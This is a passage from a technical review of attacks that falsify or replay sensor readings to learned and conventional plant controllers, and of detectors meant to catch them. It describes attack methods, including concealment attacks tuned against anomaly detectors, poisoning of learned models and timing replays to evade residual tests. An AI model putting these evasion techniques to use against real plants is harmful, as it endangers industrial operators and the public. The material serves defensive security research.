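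Two of the four policies came from robust training methods, and they did no better overall than the ordinary ones. This is weaker evidence against worst-case training than it may seem, because the adversaries in those two methods disturbed the cart's motion or the policy's actions, not its observations. The policies' robustness did not carry over to a different kind of disturbance, but this does not show that it would fail against larger disturbances of the same kind.

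Adding noise directly to the observations during training reduced returns to nearly zero, but randomising the simulated cart and pole helped. In a test with noise on both observations and actions, the average tracking error fell from 2.53 with ordinary training to 0.35 with the widest randomisation, although the results for ordinary training varied enormously. Some robustness therefore carried over from variations in the cart and pole to noise in the readings. The same method had no clear advantage on a harder task with a simulated drone.

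### A new attacker against hardened policies

A stricter test is to train a policy against one attacker, then expose it to another with the same budget. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this with policies trained to earn rewards while keeping a separate safety cost low. In CarCircle, a simulated car drives in a circle and incurs a safety cost of 1 for each step it spends beyond a side boundary. An episode lasts at most 300 steps.

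The attacker has no access to the policy's network and never sends it test inputs. It has 20 recordings of safe operation and a simulator of the same task. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker trains its own controller in the simulator. Alongside it, a scoring network learns to tell the states this controller visits from those in the safe recordings. A high score serves as a guess that a state is unsafe.
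2. A second network learns from the recordings to predict the next observation from the current one and the action.
3. At each step of the attack, the software tries small changes to the current reading. It uses the attacker's controller to guess the resulting action, predicts the next observation and scores it.
4. After 25 rounds of adjustment, it sends the altered reading to the real policy.

When the attacker could change each number in the observation by up to 0.10, the average cost on CarCircle was 96.8, compared with 1.1 without an attack. Fan and colleagues then attacked six policies that other researchers had already hardened. The table gives the average safety cost under attack.

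| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Against an attacker that lowers reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Against an attacker that raises cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| With random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| KL regulariser, version "kl" | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| KL regulariser, version "klmc" | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| KL regulariser, version "klmr" | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded |

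The first three hardened policies had been trained on falsified readings. On CarCircle, they coped well with random errors of the same size, with costs of 0.1 to 15 compared with 48 for the unhardened policy, but their costs rose to 65 to 72 against the new attacker. On DroneRun, they did worse than the unhardened policy.

The best evidence that robustness carries over comes from the regularised policies, which were trained with a penalty like the one Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. One of them cut the cost on CarCircle from 96.8 to 0.8, although it had not encountered this attacker in training. Even when Fan and colleagues let the attacker use the policy's own gradients, the cost rose only to 7.5. Small changes to the sensor readings have less effect on a smooth policy's actions, whichever attacker makes them, so this protection plausibly extends to new attackers with small budgets.

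Without an attack, regularisation more than halved the return on DroneRun, from 1,137 to 553. The "klmr" policy earned almost nothing there even without an attack, so Fan and colleagues excluded it. They tested only one trained policy for each combination of task and defence, so some of the differences in the table may come from chance in training.

Driving more slowly was a simpler precaution that also worked in CarRun, a task with a speed limit. Some policies had learned to do this, and they earned a reward of 721 to 794 without an attack, compared with 853 for the faster policy. Under attack, their safety cost was zero at budgets up to 0.10 and between 29 and 68 at 0.20, where the faster policy's was 257.

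The study also shows a weakness in the scoring used by many benchmarks. On a driving task called MetaDrive, the largest attack lowered the return only from 256.5 to 246.7 but raised the average number of speeding steps from 0.01 to 11.93. A benchmark that reports only the return would rate this policy as highly robust.

In a final test, Fan and colleagues attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track by altering the processed camera and motion data that reached its policy. This is close to a real man-in-the-middle attack because the camera worked normally and the false data entered between the camera and the policy. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. It stayed on the track in all 5 runs with random errors of the same size and in all 20 runs without an attack.

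All of these attacks stay within a fixed perturbation budget and start a new search at each step. The study is strong evidence that protection against one small-budget attacker sometimes extends to another, but it did not test any of the hardened policies against a replay attack.

### Perturbations linked over time

Supporters of worst-case training can respond by keeping the limit on perturbation size and modeling the attacker's changes as a connected sequence. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) introduced an attacker whose change at each step must stay close to its change at the previous step. The readings then drift rather than jump, which is more realistic.

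Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, apply this idea to controllers with safety limits. If pₜ is the change to the reading at step t, their attacker must satisfy

‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖ ≤ ε̄ₜ, where ε̄ₜ = ε̄ₜ₋₁ + α‖pₜ₋₁‖

in addition to the usual budget ε. The factor α lies between 0 and 1, so the permitted jump widens over time and the attack can become more aggressive.

The training method has two parts. The first estimates the worst possible safety cost and keeps it below a limit. For each state, the software finds the actions that a reading within the budget could trigger, and assumes that the policy takes the one with the highest cost. This gives a recursive equation like the one for ordinary Q-values, with the worst action in place of the best. The second part discourages predictable patterns in the rewards, to make it harder for an attacker to learn how to lower them.

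The table shows the average safety cost under the time-linked attacker for four tasks in which a simulated ball or car moves in a circle or runs along a corridor.

| Task | No hardening | Trained with random noise | Trained against a cost-raising attacker | TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 75.4 | 72.8 | 25.3 | 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 241.5 | 140.4 | 29.3 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 38.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
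| Car-Run | 30.8 | 34.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

TCRL had the lowest cost on all four tasks and also earned the highest return under this attack. The gain in safety was very large on Ball-Run, but on Car-Circle even the unhardened policy was nearly as safe. The reduction of up to 190.77 times that Xu and colleagues highlight comes from comparing TCRL on Car-Run with the policy trained on random noise. On that task, the policy trained against a cost-raising attacker was already almost as safe as TCRL.

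When Xu and colleagues removed the cost estimate, the cost rose on every task, to 27.6 on Ball-Run and 20.5 on Car-Run. Removing the reward terms mainly lowered the return. The protection therefore seems to come from considering every action a false reading could trigger, which is a form of worst-case training.

Each method did best against the attacker it was designed for. Against the older cost-raising attacker, the policy trained on that attacker was safer than TCRL on all four tasks. On Ball-Circle, for instance, its cost was 8.6, compared with 15.6 for TCRL.

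Linking the changes over time also doesn't make the model cover replays. The linked attacker has the same budget plus an extra rule, so an attacker without that rule could already send every sequence the linked attacker can send. In the linear example, the limit of 0.12 covers both linked and unlinked errors. The extra rule has no effect once ε̄ₜ grows to 2ε, because two changes that each stay within ε can differ by at most 2ε.

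A more restricted attacker can do more damage in experiments. The 2023 paper suggests that this is because the restriction leaves fewer sequences to search, so the software finds a strong one more easily. Linked attacks are therefore a better test of robustness to small perturbations, but they still exclude an attacker whose false readings differ from the true ones by as much as the plant drifts.

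### Learning to recognise an attack

Another approach is to give the policy a history of readings and train it to work out what is wrong with them. Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *ARMOR*, developed such a controller for drones whose sensors an attacker biases from outside, for example by GPS spoofing. They argue that adversarial training protects only against the attack patterns used in training. They also point out that limits on unsafe actions can fail, because a drone misled about its position may take a dangerous action that appears to be within the limits.

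ARMOR trains in two stages. In simulation, a "teacher" network receives the drone's sensor readings and the true details of the attack (which sensor is false, by how much and for how long). It condenses these into a short description of the drone's state, and a policy learns to fly from that description. A "student" network then learns to produce the same description from recent readings alone. The real drone uses only the student and the policy. Dash and colleagues report that the controller handles attacks better than conventional safe-learning methods do, including kinds of attack absent from its training.

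Extra memory could help the student against a channel attacker who controls only some of the sensors. A drone whose GPS position drifts east while its accelerometers register no movement has evidence of a false reading. But if an attacker replays every sensor's readings from the same normal flight, the student receives the same history as it did on that flight and has no basis for a different description, however much memory it has.

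Some evidence also suggests that retraining against known attacks leaves controllers vulnerable to similar ones. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker to knock over a simulated four-legged robot by pushing it, with sideways pushes allowed in only one direction. After they retrained the walking policy to withstand these pushes, a new attacker knocked the robot over by pushing from the other side. The retraining test used only pushes, but in other tests the group made one of the most robust walking policies of the time lose its balance on flat ground by adding small, smoothly changing errors to its readings and commands.

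### What any feedback controller suffers

The controller in the linear example is the proportional part of an ordinary PID controller, which involves no learning, and the replay defeats it completely. Loss of feedback is a problem for every controller that depends on sensor readings.

A PID controller does not correct a constant sensor bias, because its integral part keeps adjusting the command until the biased reading matches the target. If a thermometer reads 5 degrees too high, the controller makes the room 5 degrees too cold and holds it there.

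Model-predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly uses a model of the plant to plan the next few commands, has the same weakness. Tian, Sun and Qiao (2023), in *Sensor Attacks and Resilient Defense on HVAC Systems*, simulated a building whose MPC adjusts the air conditioning to follow a power target from the electricity market. The attacker falsifies the room and supply-air temperature readings to make the building miss the target, but avoids combinations that would trigger its fault-detection rules. One rule raises an alarm if the air entering the room appears warmer than the room by more than a small tolerance.

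The typical gap between actual and target power was 0.92 kW with accurate temperatures and 9.76 kW under the attack, which triggered none of the rules' alarms. Tian and colleagues then replaced the controller with one that plans for the worst false temperatures within a set based on those rules, which reduced the gap to 2.64 kW. A more detailed simulation gave similar results.

This defence combines the first two views of the threat by designing for the worst attack that the building's detector would accept. It worked because the fault rules, which apply to one moment at a time, kept the false temperatures within a fairly narrow range. It would be much harder to apply to a replay that satisfies every rule while the building's true temperature moves far from the replayed readings.

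### What learning may add

In the linear example, an error of 0.1 in the reading changes the command by exactly 0.06. An engineer can calculate a similar figure for a PID controller from its settings. A policy learned by a neural network has no setting that gives such a figure, and without regularisation it may react much more sharply.

An attacker may also be able to imitate a learned policy well enough to plan attacks elsewhere, as Fan and colleagues did. *On Deep Reinforcement Learning Security for Industrial Internet of Things* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated attacker that watches a learned industrial controller at work and estimates the reward it was trained to maximise. The attacks succeeded more often when the control model was more accurate, so a better controller may also be easier to attack.

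Simpler controllers are not always more dependable. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) compared neural controllers with short formulas that approximate them, which engineers often prefer because they are readable. The formulas had many more patterns of motion in which the system never reached its goal. The study did not involve sensor attacks.

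Conventional controllers also differ in how well they withstand attacks. *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)* (2017) tested several controllers for lines of closely spaced cars that share data by radio. One attack with false data caused crashes only with the controller that used the received positions directly. How a controller uses each reading can matter more than whether it was designed by hand or trained.

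### Direct comparisons

Very few published experiments expose a learned and a conventional controller to the same false readings. The clearest is in *DRL2FC* (Dimitropoulos, Syrmakesis and Hatziargyriou, 2024), which simulates two connected power grid regions whose controllers adjust generators to keep the grid's frequency steady. It compares a Q-learning controller with PID, MPC and a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard design for linear plants.

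All four controllers, three conventional and one learned, did about equally well when demand changed. When an attacker added a constant false offset to a frequency sensor, only the learned controller brought the frequency back to normal. Learning seems to have reduced vulnerability to this attack, but the learned controller had trained in a simulator that included attacks, and the others had no comparable preparation. A fairer comparison would be with a conventional controller that estimates and subtracts a sensor's bias. The learned controller also received power flows between the regions, which may have helped it tell a false frequency from a real one. The paper is very short and does not report any replay attacks.

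In process control, the nearest comparison is Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026), *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their learned component adjusts the settings of a PID controller or the priorities of an MPC while the simulated plant runs, rather than driving the plant directly. The attacks make the sensor reading drift, add strong noise to it or freeze it at its last value. A frozen reading is similar to a replay because both cut off feedback from the plant.

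The two learning-assisted controllers had the smallest average errors. An adaptive controller and a Koopman controller, which approximates a nonlinear plant with a linear model, strayed further during the attacks, especially under drift and frozen readings. Garcés and colleagues also name ordinary PID and MPC as benchmarks, but their discussion of the results doesn't compare the learned versions with them, so it is unclear how much the learning contributed.

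Two features of the study limit what it can show about channel attacks. First, the plant is stable, so with limited commands its state stays bounded, unlike in the linear example. Second, one measure of recovery is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error after the attack to the average before it, with negative values counted as zero. A controller that returns to exactly its earlier accuracy therefore scores 0, the same as one that never recovers.

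Tian and colleagues attacked a building's model predictive controller but no learned controller. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports attacks on a learned controller for a building's battery, with performance scored relative to the same building without a learned controller. The two studies used different attacks, buildings and measures, so comparing their results can't establish which kind of controller is more vulnerable.

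### An experiment that would settle the question

A suitable experiment would use two simulated plants, one stable and the other like the linear example, in which deviations grow. On each plant, researchers would compare five controllers: PID, MPC, an ordinary learned policy, a regularised policy, and a policy with memory trained against a learned attacker. All five would have the same sensors and command limits. The researchers would tune them to perform equally well with accurate readings, since a slow or cautious controller might otherwise look robust only because it does less. They would train about 20 copies of each learned policy to distinguish real differences from chance.

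Each controller would then face small errors within a budget, errors correlated over time, a slowly growing offset, replayed readings, and fake readings generated from a model the attacker had learned by eavesdropping. The attacker would prepare separately for each controller. None of the learned policies would encounter replayed or fake readings during training. Commands would reach the plant unaltered, because controllers can't be compared if their commands never arrive.

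The same detector, set to the same false alarm rate, would monitor all five. The main measures would be how long the true state stayed outside its safe range and how soon it crossed a physical limit. Only damage done before help could arrive in response to an alarm would count.

If robustness carries over, the policies that handle small errors best should also keep the plant within its limit longest during the replay, and comparing them with PID and MPC should show whether training improved on conventional control. For the unstable plant, however, the linear example predicts that all the controllers without memory will cross the limit at about the same time, and that the size of the gap when the replay begins will matter far more than how the policy was trained.

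## Whether a controller without a plant model can detect false readings

The residual test in the previous section computes y′ − 1.1y − u, so it requires knowing that the plant multiplies its state by 1.1. A controller trained by Q-learning doesn't have that number, so it seems to have nothing to compare the readings with.

Researchers disagree about how much protection a controller loses by not having a plant model. Rani and Franceschetti (2023), in *Detection of Man-in-the-Middle Attacks in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the Q-function is an implicit model of the plant, because its values depend on how the plant behaves. Other researchers instead train a separate network to predict the next reading from recorded data.

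### Bellman deviation detection

If the Q-values are right, the Bellman equation holds on average. The gap between its two sides at a single step is the temporal-difference error,

d = Q̂(s, a) − r − γ · V̂(s′)

where Q̂ is the controller's estimate and V̂(s′) is the highest Q-value at the next state. Readings from the real plant should keep the average of d near zero, while readings from a faulty copy of the plant may not.

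Rani and Franceschetti turned this into a detector and extended it in March 2026. The extended version works as follows:

1. After each step, compute d and file it under the state-action pair that produced it.
2. Average the errors for each pair, to cancel out the plant's randomness and any noise in the reward.
3. Discard pairs that have occurred too rarely for their averages to be reliable.
4. Find the largest remaining average, ignoring its sign, and raise an alarm if it exceeds (1 + γ)ε.

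Here ε bounds the error in the controller's Q-values. The test also needs a reward at every step, so engineers have to keep calculating rewards after training ends.

The 2023 threshold was harder to use because it required a lower estimate of the error in the attacker's model, which a defender has little way of knowing. The 2026 threshold depends only on the defender's own error.

### Where the guarantee comes from

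Without an attack, the long-run average for a pair is

[Q̂(s, a) − Q\*(s, a)] + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [V\*(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first part is at most ε in size and the second at most γε. The average therefore stays within (1 + γ)ε, and the detector raises no false alarm in the long run.

During an attack, the readings follow the attacker's model P̂ instead of the true probabilities P. This adds a term called the value drift:

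Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)] · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V\*(s′)]

The drift measures how much the attacker's mistakes change the expected value of what happens next. The minimum value drift, Φ, is its smallest size over all the state-action pairs. Errors in the Q-values can hide up to (1 + γ)ε of the drift, so the largest average is at least Φ − (1 + γ)ε. To be sure of crossing the threshold, the defender needs

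Φ − (1 + γ)ε > (1 + γ)ε, or Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε

With γ at 0.4 and ε at 0.1, the threshold is 0.14 and the required drift is 0.28. Suppose a pair leads to one of two states, one worth 3 more than the other. An attacker who gets the probabilities wrong by 0.1 creates a drift of 0.3 at that pair, which is enough to cause an alarm. An error of 0.05 creates a drift of 0.15, which may or may not cause one.

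The detector uses the largest average, so one frequently visited pair with enough drift will expose the attacker even if the drift is zero everywhere else.

An attacker who is active only part of the time lowers the average drift, because genuine readings are mixed with the false ones. If the attack runs half the time, the average drift falls from 0.3 to 0.15, but the guarantee requires 0.56.

### Attacks that cause no drift

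An attacker with a perfect model has P̂ = P, so the drift is zero for every pair and the test can't detect the attack. The statistical-duplicate attack and the perfect illusory attack are both of this kind. In a plant with no randomness, such as the water tank with constant demand, a learning attacker quickly gets a perfect model, because it can copy each transition exactly after seeing it once.

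The attacker's model doesn't have to be good, however. In the first section, an attacker held the tank's reading at 40 per cent until the tank overflowed. The controller expects running the pump at 40 to be worth 100. The reported next level is 40 again, which is inside the permitted band, so the reward is 1 and the discounted future value is 0.99 × 100 = 99. The temporal-difference error is

100 − 1 − 99 = 0

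at every step, and the alarm never sounds. Even the first jump from 59 to 40 produces an error of zero, because both levels are worth 100. A residual test would expect a reading of 42 after a minute of pumping and find the error immediately.

The problem is that the reward is the same for every level from 40 to 60. If it instead fell linearly from 1 at a level of 50 to 0 at 40 and 60, holding the reading at 40 would produce an error of about 0.9 at every step. That is well above the threshold of about 0.2 for an ε of 0.1.

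Rani and Franceschetti define system discernibility as γ times the standard deviation of the values across the states. If all states have the same value, discernibility is zero and detection is impossible. They advise designers to consider discernibility, but a reward that makes attacks detectable may not be the one that best describes the plant's purpose.

Replaying recorded readings is closely related to inventing them. According to the 2026 paper, the attacker learns most effectively by eavesdropping and counting how often each transition occurs. If the controller repeats its commands during a looped recording, the loop gives the same averages as readings invented from those counts. A loop of 21 readings is a small sample and may cause noticeable drift, but a month-long loop probably won't.

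### How long the defender has to learn

Both sides improve with more data. The attacker's drift shrinks in proportion to 1/√t_b, where t_b is the number of transitions it has observed, so four times as much eavesdropping halves the drift. The defender's Q-value error must shrink at the same rate. Learning Q-values to an accuracy of ε takes a number of steps proportional to 1/[(1 − γ)³ε²]. Combining the two gives the defender's learning time:

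tₐ ∝ t_b · (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³

If the attacker listens for twice as long, the defender has to train for twice as long. Detectors that start with a plant model face the same linear relation, so the lack of a model doesn't change how the defender's task grows. It does change the multiplier, which depends heavily on γ:

| Discount factor γ | (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³ |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 3,610 |
| 0.99 | About 4 million |

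The formula leaves out a constant, so these figures are not exact ratios of training times. If the constant were 1, a week of eavesdropping would require nine weeks of training at γ = 0.4 and about 76,000 years at γ = 0.99. Raising γ may lengthen the required training less in a plant where it also makes the states differ more in value, because those larger differences increase the drift. This does not happen in the tank, where every level in the band has the same value at any γ.

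A simulator can produce years of experience in hours, but ε measures the distance from the real plant's Q-values, so more training in a slightly wrong simulator will not bring ε to zero. Engineers who have an accurate simulator already have the plant model that a residual test needs. The learned controllers at ENEOS and Fadhili both trained on simulators, so the companies running them have a plant model even if the policies contain none.

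The 2026 paper also states that no detector could beat the linear relation. But the proof relies on the condition Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε, which comes from the Bellman test, so it doesn't clearly rule out a better detector of another kind.

### The random-walk experiment

The published test uses a very small problem, in which a walker stands on one of 11 positions, numbered −5 to 5, and chooses to step left, stay or step right. It lands where it intended 60 per cent of the time, one place to either side 30 per cent of the time, and two places away 10 per cent of the time. The reward is 5 in the centre and falls by 1 with each step away, to 0 at the ends, where the walker gets stuck. The discount factor is 0.4.

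The defender learned by ordinary Q-learning, and the attacker counted transitions. In one demonstration, the defender trained for five episodes of 1,000 steps each, and the attacker observed one episode. The largest average deviation stayed below the threshold without an attack but settled above it during the attack.

Rani and Franceschetti then varied both learning times and ran 1,000 trials for each combination. As the theory predicts, a roughly straight line separated the combinations where the defender usually detected the attack from those where it usually missed it.

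This result confirms the linear relation in favourable conditions. Every position has a distinct reward for its distance from the centre, so false transitions tend to change the expected value. γ is also low enough that a reward three steps away counts only 6 per cent as much as an immediate one. The experiment measured how often the defender caught the attacker, but not how much damage the attacker could do before being caught.

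### Long averages and large plants

All of these guarantees are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as the number of readings grows without limit. The theorem still holds if the attack starts long after the detector does, but the alarm may come very late. Suppose a pair's average has stayed at zero through a year of genuine readings, and an attack then adds a drift of 0.3 at each visit. If the pair keeps occurring at the same rate, its average takes ten and a half months to reach the threshold of 0.14.

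Restarting the average every day would shorten the delay. But a short average is noisier, and the theorems don't give a false alarm rate for it.

The guarantees also apply only to a finite list of states. An engineer could divide the ranges of four sensors into 20 steps each, which gives 160,000 states. With three possible commands, there are 480,000 state-command pairs, and a plant with one reading a minute would need at least 333 days to visit each pair once. A well-run plant visits only a small fraction of them, and discarding the rest keeps the test usable. But the test then doesn't check the attacker's readings in unusual conditions, where the attacker's model is likely to be worst. It checks them only in common conditions, where the attacker has had the most data to learn from.

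Industrial controllers usually estimate Q-values with a neural network or a similar function instead of a table. The 2026 paper leaves that case to future work. The main obstacle is ε, because engineers have no general way to bound the error of a neural network's Q-values on a real plant.

### The linear-quadratic version

Linear plants allow continuous readings without a table. Rani (2023), in *Secure Reinforcement Learning And The Detection Of Man-In-The-Middle Attacks*, a master's thesis, includes an early text of a version that appeared at a control conference in 2024. The plant follows x′ = Ax + Bu + w, where w is random noise, and the cost of each step is a quadratic function of the state x and the command u. The controller minimises the average cost per step, λ, so there is no discount factor. The deviation at each step is

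d = Q̂(x, u) + λ̂ − c − V̂(x′)

where c is the cost of the step. The best Q-function for such a plant is also quadratic, so a limited set of coefficients describes it everywhere. The detector can therefore pool all the steps into one average, which it divides by the average squared size of the states and commands.

This removes the need to revisit each state, but it has the same weakness as the 2023 threshold, because the defender needs a lower estimate of how far the attacker's model shifts the values. The defender also needs bounds on the errors in Q̂ and λ̂.

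The thesis's proof has a gap. It measures the attacker's error with the matrix M = CᵀVC − ĈᵀVĈ, where C combines A and B, Ĉ is the attacker's estimate of C, and V gives the value of each state. The proof assumes that, for every combination y of state and command, |yᵀMy| is at least the smallest singular value of M times the squared length of y. This is true only if yᵀMy has the same sign for every y. But there are combinations that bring the true plant's next state to zero, for which yᵀMy is zero or negative, and others that bring the attacker's predicted state to zero, for which it is zero or positive.

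The deviation can average zero even when the readings are false. In the linear plant from the previous section, x′ = 1.1x + u, suppose the attacker's model is x′ = 1.2x + u and the command is −1.15x. The true next state is then −0.05x and the false one is 0.05x. Both have the same value because the value depends on the square of the state.

The argument can probably be repaired by considering only the commands that the controller gives. With u = −0.6x, the true plant halves its state at each step, and the attacker escapes detection only if its invented readings also halve, with or without a change of sign. Many wrong models meet this condition. An attacker who believes that the plant follows x′ = 1.2x + 1.167u is wrong about both numbers, yet 1.2 − 0.6 × 1.167 is also about 0.5. A residual test can't detect this attacker either, because the two errors cancel while the controller follows its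 fixed rule. Adding a watermark to the commands would stop the errors from cancelling.

### Learning a model from recordings

Engineers can build a detector without using the controller's Q-values. They record normal operation, train a network to predict the next reading from the current reading and command, and use its prediction errors as residuals. The network gives the detector a model of the plant, even though the controller has none. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021), which proposed early benchmarks for this approach, calls the principle "anomaly detection by prediction failure".

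*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained policies for each task. The paper's own detector, ACTI, trains one network to predict how the state will change and another to infer the old state from the new one. It compares the two networks' errors with their normal levels at that point in an episode, then averages the result over 20 steps.

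The table gives results for five of the detectors. The first measure is the chance that a faulty reading gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Chance of ranking correctly | False alarms when catching 95% of faulty readings | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| Several networks predicting a range of next states (PEDM) | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
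| One network predicting the next state | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
| Distance of each reading from the normal average | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| CUSUM applied to the readings themselves | 0.740 | 50.5% | 182.5 |

Detectors that predict the next state did better than those that only check whether a reading looks unusual. ACTI without its backward network, using only the forward one, ranked readings about as well as the full version and raised alarms about two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler version.

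The detectors need little data. Each trained on 30 episodes of normal operation, and ACTI used 40 more to learn the normal pattern of errors and set the threshold. Scoring a step took under two millionths of a second. But the thresholds allowed false alarms on about 5 per cent of normal steps, or about 72 a day in a plant with a reading every minute. ACTI also compares each step with the same step in earlier episodes, which suits a batch process but not a column that runs for months without a restart.

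These tests used faults rather than attacks, and the main comparison covered random noise, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings and a sticking actuator. The researchers added the first three to finished recordings, so the policy never acted on the false readings. The closest test to a replay attack was a delay of up to ten steps, which they could test properly on only two tasks. ACTI's score there fell to about 0.68, because a delayed reading is genuine and only its timing is wrong.

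Simple detectors can also do well on faults. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used only the average reading over an episode and a measure of similarity to the training data. Its detector was about 5 percentage points more accurate than strong alternatives and needed about 600 times less computation. But an attacker who replays normal readings would reproduce both statistics.

### Guarantees based on normal data

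Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, built a detector from five networks trained to reconstruct each new state from the previous one. They set the detection threshold using reconstruction errors recorded during normal operation, and say this guarantees a chosen rate of detection.

Normal data alone can't guarantee that the method detects 95 per cent of anomalies. The method sets its threshold so low that 95 per cent of normal errors exceed it. Anomalies will exceed it as often only if their errors are at least as large as normal ones. That is a reasonable assumption for a broken sensor, but an attacker can send readings that fit the model better than real ones do, as the learned illusory attack on HalfCheetah apparently did.

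The low threshold also causes false alarms. The detector raises an alarm only if the errors of all five networks exceed the threshold, but if those errors were independent, this would still happen on 77 per cent of normal steps. In tests on four simulated tasks with altered gravity, altered masses or random changes to the actions, the detector's ranking score was between 0.73 and 0.81, while PEDM's was between 0.65 and 0.80.

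### Learned detectors against an attacker

The clearest test of consistent false readings used a camera-based controller. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) examines LeWorldModel, which plans with a learned internal simulation. It measures "surprise", the squared difference between the predicted and actual next images after the network compresses both. The attacker made a block appear 17 pixels from its true position in 498 short clips.

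| False images | Increase in surprise | Clips flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One isolated frame | 23 to 132 times | 100% |
| Every frame, following a consistent false path | 2.8 to 5.6 times | 42–59%, with 5% false alarms |

A single false frame makes the block seem to jump, which the model easily detects. When a whole sequence of false frames is consistent, the model misses about half the attacks. It still does much better than chance, because the false frames don't perfectly match what the camera would show.

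Detectors for industrial plants have failed against much cruder attacks. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) attacked four published detectors that learn normal behaviour from process data. They replaced readings with constants, replays or simulated noise, without knowledge of the plant's physics. Three of the four detectors were vulnerable. In some cases a constant reading, which a person looking at the data would have noticed, reduced the share of anomalies detected to zero.

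Erba and Tippenhauer trace the failures to what each detector checks. Readings from a real process should agree with one another, change over time as the physics requires, and have the right amount of noise. A detector that examines each sensor separately, for example, can't detect that a tank's level is constant while its inlet flow is high. The fourth detector resisted the attacks because of the properties it checked. Erba and Tippenhauer had expected some of the other detectors to resist too because of their designs. The failure of those detectors suggests that good scores on recorded attacks are weak evidence that a detector has learned the physics.

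*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) describes an attacker who has a copy of the detector and repeatedly adjusts the false readings until the detector no longer flags them. When the attacker could change the readings of only some sensors, this worked better than a replay because the adjusted readings still agreed with the untouched ones. The attack ran in real time on an industrial testbed, so the computation is fast enough for practical use.

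An attacker can also target the recordings used for training. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), the attacker corrupts a learned model through the data that engineers use to update it. Against an aggressive version of the attack on a robot pushing task, a CUSUM test on the residuals of a clean earlier model caught 40 per cent of the poisoned sequences, with false alarms on 6 per cent of the clean ones. Subtler versions were harder to distinguish from clean data. If a plant's detector is regularly retrained on recent readings, it could therefore learn to accept an attacker's false readings.

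### A trial on a pilot plant

No published experiment compares the Bellman test with a learned model and an engineer's model on the same physical plant. A pilot-scale tank or heating system would suit this comparison, since researchers could safely let it leave its normal range. A second set of sensors on separate wiring would record the true state, and independent interlocks would stay active throughout.

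All three detectors would receive the same readings and commands. The Bellman test and the learned model would train on the same recordings, so that neither had more information, while the residual test would use the engineers' own equations or simulator. Researchers would use several further months of normal operation to set each detector's threshold so that it gave one false alarm a month. At one reading a minute, that is one false alarm in 43,200 readings, which is much stricter than the 5 per cent in Mittag and colleagues' comparison.

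The attacks would include frozen readings, replays of different lengths, and invented readings from models the attacker had learned over an hour, a day, a week or a month. The controller would act on the false readings, as it would in a real attack. Each attack would also need a comparison run with the same schedule and no attack. Mittag and colleagues found that eight of their 15 detectors appeared to detect faults in normal episodes, only because their scores changed as an episode went on. A physical plant never repeats a run exactly, so the researchers would have to choose at random which runs to attack and repeat each type many times.

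The main measure would be whether the alarm came before the true state left its safe range. If the Bellman test met this standard with an amount of data that a plant could realistically collect, a controller could detect false readings in time without a model. If the learned model met it with less data or a shorter delay, there would be little reason to rely on Q-values, since the same recordings would produce a better detector. If only the engineers' model detected the attacker who had listened for a month, plants with learned controllers would still need a conventional model for security.

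The researchers should run the trial with two reward functions, one that rewards all levels in the permitted band equally and one that peaks in the middle of the band. The tank calculation predicts that the Bellman test will miss a frozen reading with the first function and catch it with the second. The other two detectors should catch it with both.

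## Whether secret test signals expose replayed readings, and what to do after an alarm

Each detector in that trial would test whether a reading follows from the previous reading and the command. A replay can pass such tests. In the linear example's unstable plant, x′ = 1.1x + u + w, the controller sends u = −0.6y, so replayed readings make it repeat its recorded commands. The residuals then look normal however accurate the model is.

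A controller with memory bases its commands on more than the current reading. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, by Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, gives the condition under which this offers no lasting protection against a replay. Suppose the controller keeps a running estimate of the state and moves it halfway towards each new reading. During a replay, the difference between its estimate and the one it held at the same point in the recording shrinks by a factor of (1.1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 at each step. After five steps, less than a thousandth of the difference remains, and the commands match the recorded ones again.

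*A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (Chen, Cecilia and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for nonlinear plants. If the estimator gradually forgets its starting point, a residual test can catch the replay only in its first moments. An attacker can avoid detection even then by waiting to start the replay until the live readings resemble the start of the recording. An estimator whose error grows during a replay would eventually trigger the alarm, but it would also let an attacker destabilise the plant by replaying readings, without touching the commands.

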